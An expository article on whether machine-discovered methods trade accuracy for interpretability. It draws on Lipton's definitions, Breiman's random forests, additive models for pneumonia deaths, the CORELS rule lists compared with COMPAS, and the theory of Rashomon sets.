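# Accuracy and interpretability in machine-discovered methods

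## What accuracy and interpretability mean, and why they might conflict

Computers now find many methods that people once had to work out, such as rules for predicting illness, programs for packing boxes, formulas that fit physical measurements and proofs of theorems. Usually a person chooses a score, such as the share of correct predictions, and a machine searches for the method that scores best. Accuracy is how well the resulting method does what it was optimised for. Interpretability is how far a person can follow the method, predict what it will do and say why it works. For at least twenty-five years researchers have disagreed about whether the most accurate method a machine can find tends to be the one people understand least.

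Suppose an insurer wants to predict which drivers will file a claim next year. A three-line rule could do it: if the driver filed a claim in the past two years, predict a claim; otherwise, if the driver is under 22 and drives more than 20,000 kilometres a year, predict a claim; otherwise, predict none. A large neural network could also do it, by passing the same records through millions of numerical weights that training has adjusted to reduce its errors. An agent can apply the rule over the telephone, but nobody can do that with the network. It is a black box, meaning that its workings are too complicated for its users to follow.

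According to the magazine Nautilus, a modeller named Malioutov once offered an insurance company a choice between an accurate but inscrutable neural network and a less accurate set of rules that he could explain in simple terms. The company chose the rules, even though it was mathematically sophisticated and cared about every percentage point.

### Reading a method, predicting it and knowing why it works

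The insurer gave up accuracy for a model it could read, which is one thing people mean by interpretability. A second is being able to work out by hand what the model would predict for a given customer, which the insurer's staff could presumably also do. A third is knowing why the model succeeds. An agent can read the three-line rule above and apply it to any driver without knowing whether young drivers with long journeys file more claims because of inexperience, night driving or the cars they can afford.

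Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without settling on a meaning. He separated three levels at which a model can be transparent:

- *Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
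- *Decomposability* applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) covers all patients with blood pressure over 150.
- *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution. For deep neural networks Lipton saw no such guarantee.

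A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with thousands of inputs is algorithmically transparent, but no person could simulate it, and Lipton argued that a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees before counting them as simulatable. Even a weight that looks meaningful can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

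Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, proposed calling a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, which an experimenter can test. In a pilot study, they found that typical examples, together with examples that the typical ones fail to represent, helped people understand and reason about complex data. Testing prediction is attractive because it relies on a count of correct answers rather than an author's opinion. But the definition is rather permissive, because someone who has watched a black box long enough may predict its results well without knowing how it works.

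Neither Lipton's levels nor Kim's test establishes why a method works. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, reserve "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its connection to existing scientific knowledge. Their example is the formulas physicists wrote to describe how density varies inside halos of dark matter. Cosmologists know the form of these formulas and how each parameter changes the curve, but they cannot explain why halos have that density profile. A model can also be explainable without being interpretable. A detailed simulation of the universe using Newtonian gravity is based on principles every physicist knows, yet nobody could reproduce its output by hand.

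### Interpretable by design, or explained after the fact

People can understand a machine-discovered method in two ways. They can restrict the search to short rules, small trees or compact formulas, so that the result is interpretable by design. Or they can let the machine return whatever scores best and explain it afterward, which the literature calls "post hoc" explanation. Such an explanation might be a plain-language sentence, a list of similar past cases, a map of the pixels that mattered, or a simple approximation from a tool such as LIME or SHAP.

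The journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that explaining a model's decisions afterwards doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the model is unchanged. But the explanation may be wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. Those words may sound plausible but misdescribe how the first model chose. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels whose change would most affect an image classifier's output, have a similar problem, since changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. Lipton adds that people, too, may decide by one process and explain by another.

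So the conflict between accuracy and interpretability, if there is one, concerns the restriction on the search.

### Why a restriction might cost accuracy

The case for a trade-off needs very little mathematics. Let F be the class of all methods a machine could return, and let G be the part of F that people can follow, for instance all trees with at most five questions. Write R(f) for the error rate of a method f over every case it will ever meet. Every member of G also belongs to F, so anyone who searches F can pick the best member of G if nothing better turns up. Hence

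min R(f) over F ≤ min R(g) over G.

Restricting the search to G therefore either lowers accuracy or leaves it unchanged. Gambhir and colleagues use much the same nesting to rank models by "expressivity". They call one model more expressive than another if it can approximate every function the other can.

The inequality is certain, but it is weaker than the belief people base on it. It doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost, if any, or whether the best method in F is hard to understand. It also compares the best members of two classes over all future cases, whereas a real machine can learn only from a finite number of past cases.

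An example with invented numbers shows how much that last point matters. An insurer covers 100 towns of equal size. In 95 of them each driver has a 40% chance of filing a claim, and in the other 5 the chance is 60%. The restricted class contains only methods that give the same answer for every driver. The best of these predicts no claim and is wrong for 41% of drivers (0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 60). The larger class allows a separate answer for each town. Its best method predicts a claim in the 5 risky towns and none elsewhere, and is wrong for 40% of drivers. The restriction therefore raises the error rate by one percentage point, which is consistent with the inequality.

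Now the insurer has to learn the answers from records of three drivers per town. It gives each town the answer that fits most of the three. In a town with a 40% claim rate, there is a 35.2% chance that at least two of the three filed a claim, which leads the insurer to choose the wrong answer. In a risky town, the chance of wrongly choosing "no claim" is the same. A wrong choice raises a town's error from 40% to 60%, so the average error on future drivers is 40 + 0.352 × 20, or about 47%. The single answer for everybody is based on all 300 records. It is almost always "no claim", and its error stays at 41%.

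| Error rate in the invented example | One answer for all towns | One answer per town |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, on future drivers | 41% | 40% |
| Learned from 3 records per town, on those same records | 41% | 24% |
| Learned from 3 records per town, on future drivers | 41% | 47% |
| Learned from 101 records per town, on future drivers | 41% | 40.4% |

The town-by-town method does very well on the records it learned from and worse on everyone else. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means the method has learned chance features of the sample along with the pattern. With 101 records per town, these chance features mostly average out, and the larger class does better by a little over half a point.

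I would not be safe, though, to conclude that scarce data always favour readable methods.

A limit that prevents overfitting does not necessarily make a method easier to understand. An insurer could keep a separate estimate for each town and pull it towards the overall average, which would curb overfitting without making the method easier to follow. Gambhir and colleagues make the related point that a very flexible model that would be expected to overfit can still do well if its built-in biases suit the data.

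### Where the belief came from

The best-known statement of the conflict is *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), in which the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman divided his profession into two cultures. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a model of how nature had produced the data and drew conclusions from its parameters. The other 2%, with whom he sided, treated nature's mechanism as unknown and looked for whatever predicted best.

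Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once used a tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts, and after he explained it to the judges, he overheard one say he had always known a certain district was dragging its feet. Breiman preferred random forests, which grow perhaps 100 trees, each built with some randomness, and let them vote. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten data sets. Its error rate was 3.4% against 12.4% in recognising letters, and 2.9% against 5.9% in classifying breast cancers. But he gave forests an F for interpretability, because nobody could trace how 100 trees had produced a prediction. "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," he concluded, and he advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand why afterwards.

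Breiman's comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman's simple models were linear models and trees from CART, an algorithm he had helped to publish in 1984. CART builds and prunes its trees by rules of thumb, without optimising the tree as a whole, so a good small tree may exist even when CART's tree is poor. Modern computers can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

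Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also distinguishes noisy problems, where cases with identical inputs can turn out differently, as with the drivers above. Recognising objects in pictures is not noisy in this sense, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and large neural networks have clearly outperformed other methods on such problems. Noise makes flexible models generalise worse, which leads analysts to choose simpler classes of model. It also leaves many different models about equally good, some of them probably simple. Breiman's results fit this loosely. The forest's advantage was large for letters and tiny for diabetes (24.2% error against 25.3%), but the forest halved the error for breast cancer, so a medical subject alone does not make the gain small.

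Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the firm Fair Isaac, disagreed with Breiman in a comment on the 2001 paper. He reported that his large but interpretable scorecard had slightly beaten a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy data. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum that yields a probability. The power engineers could discuss the simple model, and their comments exposed faults in the data, which made the final predictions more accurate. The inequality between F and G assumes fixed data, so it doesn't account for this kind of gain.

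In 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, illustrated the belief that more accurate models are harder to explain. Its call for proposals for a programme on explainable AI included a chart of learning performance against explainability, which sloped down from deep learning at the accurate, opaque end to decision trees at the other. The chart contained no measurements. Rudin reprinted it in a 2019 article against black-box models and called it fictional in the caption.

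Researchers still publish charts of this kind. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, include one, with the caveat that it assumes complex problems and that simple models compete well on simpler ones. Gambhir and colleagues drew another in 2026 and warned readers not to accept its ranking without question. Their vertical axis shows expressivity, whereas Mumuni and Mumuni's shows accuracy. The difference matters because a restricted class is less expressive almost by definition, but whether it is less accurate depends on the problem, the data and the search.

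Other researchers treat the matter as open. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe a debate between those who expect accuracy to fall as explainability rises and those who think this rarely happens in practice. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, call the trade-off contentious. They asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two data sets, one on telephone customers and one on smokers. They then kept the five that people understood best from the ten most useful inputs, and report that classification performance stayed high. They had not yet checked with users whether the resulting explanations were easier to understand.

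Nearly all of this dispute concerns predictors fitted to past data. Machines also discover programs, formulas, instrument designs and mathematical proofs, for which accuracy and interpretability mean different things. A program that packs boxes is scored by the number of bins it uses, so there may be no noise for a simpler program to benefit from. A proof is either correct or not, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language even if no one yet knows why the theorem is true.

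## Additive models and black boxes in predicting pneumonia deaths

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. About one patient in ten died. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for them because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Rich Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the study, recalled that one of its goals was to compare machine learning methods, from logistic regression and rule learners to neural networks.

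The researchers scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The neural networks did best, with 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and a lead of about 0.02 on another. That made them the obvious candidates for a clinical trial, but the researchers chose logistic regression instead.

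*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in 2015, describes a rule learner trained on patient data that found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent them home.

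The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways they could remove it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients or deleting asthma from the inputs. But they worried about patterns they had not noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then associate pregnancy with a lower risk of death. Nobody could look inside the network to check. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight with the wrong sign, which a person could change by hand.

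The asthma rule was accurate for the training records, which contained deaths under the care each patient had actually received. Under that care, asthma patients did die less often. But the hospital needed to know the risk to a patient who stays at home. More records of the same kind would only have strengthened the rule, and a model without it would have scored slightly worse on the test patients. In his talk, Caruana imagined a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, and said a hospital could not safely use it unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

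### How an additive model works

For their return to the problem, Caruana and colleagues used an additive model, a type that statisticians had invented in the 1980s. It gives each patient a score that is a sum of separate terms. Most terms depend on a single input, such as age, and a person can draw each of them as a curve. A few depend on two inputs and fit on a heat map. If p is the probability of death, the formula is

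log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The left-hand side is the log odds, which turns a probability into a number of any size, positive or negative. On the right, β₀ is a baseline, the same for everybody, each fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ, and each fᵢⱼ is the map for a pair of inputs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

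The model includes pairs of variables because the effect of one can depend on the other. Its predicted risk fell with age among patients with cancer but rose among those without it. Separate curves for age and cancer could not represent this, because the age curve would add the same amount at a given age whether or not the patient had cancer.

An algorithm called boosting fits the curves by making many small corrections. At the start every curve is flat, so every patient gets the average risk of 10.86%. Suppose, with invented figures, that 14% of the patients over 66 died and 6% of the younger ones. The model is then about 3 percentage points too low for the older group and 5 too high for the younger. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to these errors, using age alone, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the age curve. This raises the curve slightly for patients over 66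 and lowers it slightly for younger ones. The algorithm then fits a tree to the remaining errors using another input, and it cycles through all the inputs many times.

In ordinary boosting, each tree also corrects the errors of earlier trees, but a single tree may split on age, then blood pressure, then asthma, so the inputs' contributions cannot be separated. In the additive version, each tree uses only one input, so a thousand trees for age still add up to one curve for age.

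After fitting a curve for each input, the algorithm ranks all pairs of inputs by how much they would reduce the remaining error, and keeps the best few. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs and therefore 1,035 possible pairs. Keeping ten worked best on held-out patients, so the finished model had 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which reduces overfitting and puts error bars on each curve.

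Such models are called Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) in the best-known software for them. Greenwell, in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, stresses that EBMs explain their output exactly, whereas tools applied to a black box afterwards usually give approximate explanations. An EBM's explanations are exact because they consist of the curves that make up the model.

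### One patient's score

Caruana and colleagues give enough of the pneumonia model's values to work out a prediction by hand. The baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. The age curve is −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point. As an example, we can take an 86-year-old with such a fever and assume for simplicity that every other term is zero.

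| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| All other terms | 0 |
| Total | −0.847 |

The total converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.847) = 0.30, so the patient has a 30% risk of dying. Without the fever, the total would be −1.847 and the risk about 14%. A 40-year-old with the same fever would have a total of −1.467 and a risk of about 19%.

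Suppose the patient also has asthma, and the asthma term contributes −0.3 (an invented value, though the model did learn a negative one). The total falls to −1.147 and the risk to 24%. A doctor who distrusts the term can change it without retraining the model. Setting it to zero restores the 30%, and redrawing it at +0.3 raises the risk to 37%. Caruana and colleagues also shift every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

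### How accurate the additive model was

The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also used the same methods to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing.

| Method | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
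|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC on pneumonia, but its lead is weak evidence that it predicts better. The test patients included fewer than 500 deaths, and by the usual formula each pneumonia AUC is uncertain by about 0.01. Differences between methods tested on the same patients are somewhat less uncertain, but it is safer to treat the model as tied with the black boxes. On readmission, where the test set is more than twenty times larger, the AUCs of the additive model and the boosted trees differ by 0.0002.

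The table omits the neural network, the method that the 1990s study rejected. If its earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression still held, it would score roughly 0.86, level with the additive model. Caruana stated directly in a later abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the new model was as accurate as the best networks trained on these data years before. Restricting the model to readable terms therefore seems to have reduced accuracy little or not at all on this problem, although nobody could have known that in the 1990s, when the readable alternatives were worse.

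Part of the improvement came from letting the algorithm fit the curves itself. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided each continuous measurement into ranges, such as ages 64 to 68 and 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression.

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time visible in a graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers in the 1990s study had not noticed either pattern. The heart-rate graph revealed a fault in the records. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients in that range; whoever compiled the data had entered every normal heart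 rate as zero.

All of these discoveries depended on a reader who knew some medicine. The age curve also jumps at 67 and again at 86, and readers could see these jumps exactly but could not explain them. Retirement might change people's activity or insurance at about 65, doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or the second jump might be an accident of the sample. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations, and that some of the curves would change if one added or removed an input and retrained the model.

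### Whether the result holds for other data

Results on two medical problems, both chosen by the method's developers, are weak evidence for a general rule. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty public data sets, ten with a yes-or-no outcome and ten with a numerical one. Two of the alternatives, linear or logistic regression and decision trees, are also interpretable. The other five were black boxes: random forests, two popular versions of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) and two neural networks. After searching for good settings over 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns).

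Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues had run a smaller version of the comparison in *GAM(e) Changer or Not* (2022). They tested five additive models against six traditional methods and also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, according to their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

The word "strict" makes this a modest claim. A strict trade-off would mean that a more interpretable model is always less accurate, so a few good results for additive models are enough to refute it. Black boxes could still be slightly more accurate on average.

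The systematic review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) collected published results from 143 papers and 430 data sets. Neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently better. The networks tended to do better on data sets that were larger or had more inputs, though this advantage was smaller in more recent studies. That fits the example of the 100 towns in the previous section, where the more flexible method needed many records per town before it performed better. Published comparisons are an imperfect sample, since many authors compare methods to promote one of them.

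*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers more kinds of readable model. It tested nine methods for predicting numerical outcomes (regression) on 137 data sets and seven for yes-or-no outcomes (classification) on 79. The regression ranking was stable, with EBMs first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and an additive model built from small neural networks. Linear models and single trees did worse. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Features of the data, such as the number of inputs or the overlap between classes, predicted the best method reasonably well for regression but hardly at all for classification.

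That study compared sixteen methods, all of which its authors consider interpretable, so it cannot measure the gap between interpretable methods and black boxes. The first-place ranking of EBMs is compatible with a large gap or none. The study does offer some evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and readability among interpretable models, since adding squares and products of the inputs to a linear model made it more accurate but produced far more terms to read. Symbolic regression is a counterexample, because its formulas stayed short and its scores were not significantly different from those of EBMs, although it did comparatively worse on larger data sets.

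The study also found that GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree instead of growing one by rules of thumb, produced trees with fewer questions and almost the same accuracy as ordinary ones, but took about a hundred times as long to train. Some of the flexible methods were also slow, so long training times are not purely a result of seeking simpler models. The extra time hardly matters for a hospital that trains a model once a year, but it might for a firm that retrains every hour.

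### Additive models against the strongest current methods

The best methods for making predictions from tables have improved since 2015. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark, compared 16 models on 51 data sets selected from 1,053 candidates. It found that newer neural networks matched or exceeded boosted trees, which had long been the leading method. "Foundation models" also did so on small data sets. These are networks that researchers train in advance on many tables, so that they can make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. Matching boosted trees is therefore a weaker result for an additive model than it was ten years ago.

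Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested their own additive model on a larger benchmark, a collection of 300 data sets called TALENT. Without having its settings tuned to each data set, the model ranked 11th of 29 methods in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. The leading methods they name include the boosted-tree methods LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, as well as several recent neural networks.

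Because ranks don't include the size of the differences between methods, Dimitriadis and colleagues also calculated the difference between each method's score and a plain neural network's on each data set. On average, their model scored slightly better than the plain network, and they describe its results as comparable to those of the leading methods. An additive model now trails the best black boxes on a typical table of data, but apparently not by much.

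This result offers only limited support for readable models, because the high-ranking model, though additive in form, is considerably harder to read than the one doctors inspected in 2015. Dimitriadis and colleagues include a term for every pair of inputs, and they report that versions with single curves alone did less well. On the pneumonia data, this design would produce 1,035 heat maps, compared with ten in Caruana's model. Some of the maps also show steep rises and falls in regions that contain no data, which could easily mislead a reader.

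Additive models may have an advantage when the cases they are applied to differ from the ones they were trained on. To test this, Dimitriadis and colleagues cut regions out of the middle of numerical data sets, trained models on the remaining data and tested them on the missing regions. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average outcome. On 18 of the 22 data sets in the final comparison, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. The mean difference was 0.25, but two data sets accounted for more than half of that, and the median was about 0.12.

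This kind of robustness would not have protected the asthma patients. These tests give the model unfamiliar combinations of inputs but keep the relation between inputs and outcome the same. A hospital that started sending asthma patients home would have changed that relation.

### Whether many curves are still simple

One objection to calling these models interpretable is their size. A doctor might go through 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues had 3,956 inputs, and nobody is going to study all 4,456 of its terms. It resembles the linear model with thousands of inputs that Lipton thought no person could simulate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses Lipton's levels to sort its methods. It classes EBMs as decomposable, meaning each part makes sense separately, and reserves "simulatable" for trees and short formulas.

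Caruana and colleagues reply that a few terms usually matter a lot and most matter very little, so experts can begin with the most important. Terms are even easier to sort for a single patient, because each contributes one number. They say that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a given patient. One of their example patients had a 93% predicted risk of readmission, and the top-ranked terms plausibly explained why. The patient had 40 inpatient visits in total, 19 of them in the past year.

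Their own figures show the limits of this reply. The six largest contributions for that patient add up to 1.49. Going from the baseline to a risk of 93% takes about 4.8, so the six graphs account for less than a third of the increase in the score. None of the remaining terms can be larger than the sixth, which was 0.19, so at least another 18 terms must have raised the score. The short list is accurate, and they acknowledge in the caption to the graphs that six terms cannot fully explain the prediction. But a doctor who reads only the short list has an incomplete explanation, which is a complaint people usually make about explanations of black boxes.

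Attempts to measure interpretability have not settled the matter. Kruschel's team rated models on six properties: additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity (whether a curve only rises or only falls) and how easy the model is to draw. Additive models score well partly because additivity is one of the criteria. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* objects that the scale gives decision trees a low rating, although small trees are commonly considered among the easiest models to follow. The paper compares interpretability only between models of the same type, by counting terms in linear models and questions in trees.

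The better defence of additive models is probably that the pneumonia doctors could look for terms that contradicted what they knew about patients one graph at a time, without having to understand the whole model at once. The asthma graph is hard to miss in a list of 56, but in a list of 4,456 the doctors would find a similar mistake only if it was sorted near the top or somebody thought to look for it.

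## Simple and complex models for predicting rearrest

The pneumonia model had 56 terms, more than anyone can keep in mind at once. In criminal justice, researchers have found a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge about as accurately as a score that many American courts use.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a risk assessment tool that dates from the 1990s and belongs to a company called Equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it is one of the most used in the United States. After an arrest, the defendant answers 137 questions, such as whether a parent has ever been in jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. The software converts the answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Judges can use the score in decisions on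 bail or parole, but they cannot see how the software calculated it.

COMPAS is a black box because its formula is a trade secret. Experts designed it without a standard machine learning algorithm, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) judges from the COMPAS documentation that people could follow the formula if the company released it. A simple model that matches the accuracy of COMPAS is therefore evidence that courts don't need a secret formula with 137 inputs. To learn whether simple models can match complicated ones, researchers also have to compare them with methods such as random forests.

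### Three rules from Broward County

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and released its data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used 6,907 of these records to look for short lists of rules. They counted defendants as reoffending if they faced a new criminal charge within two years of the COMPAS assessment. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), found this list:

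1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

The first rule that fits a defendant determines the prediction. The prediction is "no rearrest" for a 30-year-old with three prior offences and "rearrest" for one with four.

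Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts and ran CORELS ten times, each time training on nine parts and testing on the tenth. Seven runs produced these rules, sometimes in a different order, and the other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of the test defendants, and COMPAS was right for 66.0% when a medium or high score was counted as a prediction of rearrest. The difference is about 35 people in 6,907, and both figures varied by nearly two percentage points between test parts, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

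The simple and complex models are equally accurate, but their accuracy is low. About 46% of the defendants faced a new charge, so predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

Angelino and colleagues then trained eight other algorithms, including random forests and two other kinds of black box, on the same records. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This is better evidence about complexity than the tie with COMPAS, but the black boxes received only 13 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the defendant was 18 to 20, and most ran with default settings. A black box with exact ages and fuller records might do better, although COMPAS had far more information and was no more accurate.

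When the researchers allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it found an even shorter list, which was again about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, confirmed the result with a different kind of model, a weighted sum of the same two inputs, which they called "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS. They also asked 400 people on the internet to each judge 50 short descriptions of defendants. These people were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to the summary in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*.

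The rule list also helped with a dispute about race. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a misleadingly high score. The CORELS list makes errors in a similar pattern, though race is not among its inputs. Because the list is short, a reader can see where the pattern may come from. Black defendants in the Broward records tended to be younger and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6. Angelino and colleagues claim only that people can debate the list's fairness more easily, not that the list is fair.

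### What Rudin called a myth

Rudin, who worked on CORELS, generalized from cases like this one in a 2019 journal article, calling it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. A single case in which a simple model is as accurate as a complex one refutes that, so her broader claim matters more. She wrote that complex classifiers often have no significant advantage over much simpler ones when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful in themselves, such as age and number of past offences. She had never come across a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box, though she allowed that one could exist.

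Rudin suspects that published studies exaggerate the advantage of complex methods. Journals tend to reject papers that report small gains, and researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. That bias can favour either simple or complex methods, as in the published comparisons of additive models.

Her argument from typing errors is more specific to COMPAS. If clerks enter 1% of the answers wrongly, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, on a form with 130 answers, compared with 3% for three inputs. Not every error changes the score, but this may be partly why so many extra questions did not make COMPAS more accurate.

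### Why a simple model may be among the best

Three rules can match a much larger model if a problem has many models that are about equally accurate, since a few of these may be simple. Breiman called this abundance of models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, built a theory on it. Let F again be the class of all methods a machine could return. Write L̂(f) for the share of training records that a model f gets wrong, and f̂ for the model in F with the smallest share. For a margin θ of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

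R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

If the best model is wrong for 33% of defendants and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong for at most 34%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of F that belongs to the set.

Suppose F contains 100,000 models and people can follow 500 of them, which form the readable class G. Suppose also that the readable models are scattered through F at random. If 1% of all models are near-best, a readable model has a 99% chance of not being one of them. The chance that all 500 miss is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so G almost certainly contains a near-best model. With fewer near-best models, the chance falls quickly:

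| Near-best models among the 100,000 | Chance that at least one of the 500 readable models is near-best |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

One near-best model in G is enough to make a search of G worthwhile. Write L(f) for a model's error rate over all future cases, and let f\* be the best model in F by that measure. Suppose some member of G is within γ of f\*, and let ĝ be the member of G with the fewest errors on n training records. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

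L̂(ĝ) ≤ L(f\*) + γ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2n ).

The bound holds because the near-best member of G is unlikely to do worse on the training records than on future cases by more than the last term, and ĝ does at least as well as that member on the training records. With the 6,217 training records that CORELS had, a γ of 0.01 and 95% certainty, the last term is 0.016, so the training error of ĝ is at most 2.6 percentage points above the lowest possible error. If G is small, ĝ will not do much worse on future cases than it did in training.

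The weak point is the assumption that readable models are scattered at random, which Semenova and colleagues themselves call artificial. The readable models could all lie in a part of F where every model is poor. A further theorem replaces this assumption with two conditions. Every near-best model in F must have a readable model close to it, and models that are close together must have similar errors. Suppose the best model is wrong for 33% of cases, the Rashomon set includes models within two percentage points of that, and replacing a model with its readable neighbour raises the error by at most one point. Any model that is wrong for up to 34% of cases then has a readable neighbour inside the set. The argument is sound, but the first condition assumes much of what one would like to prove. A large Rashomon set helps because it allows rougher approximations.

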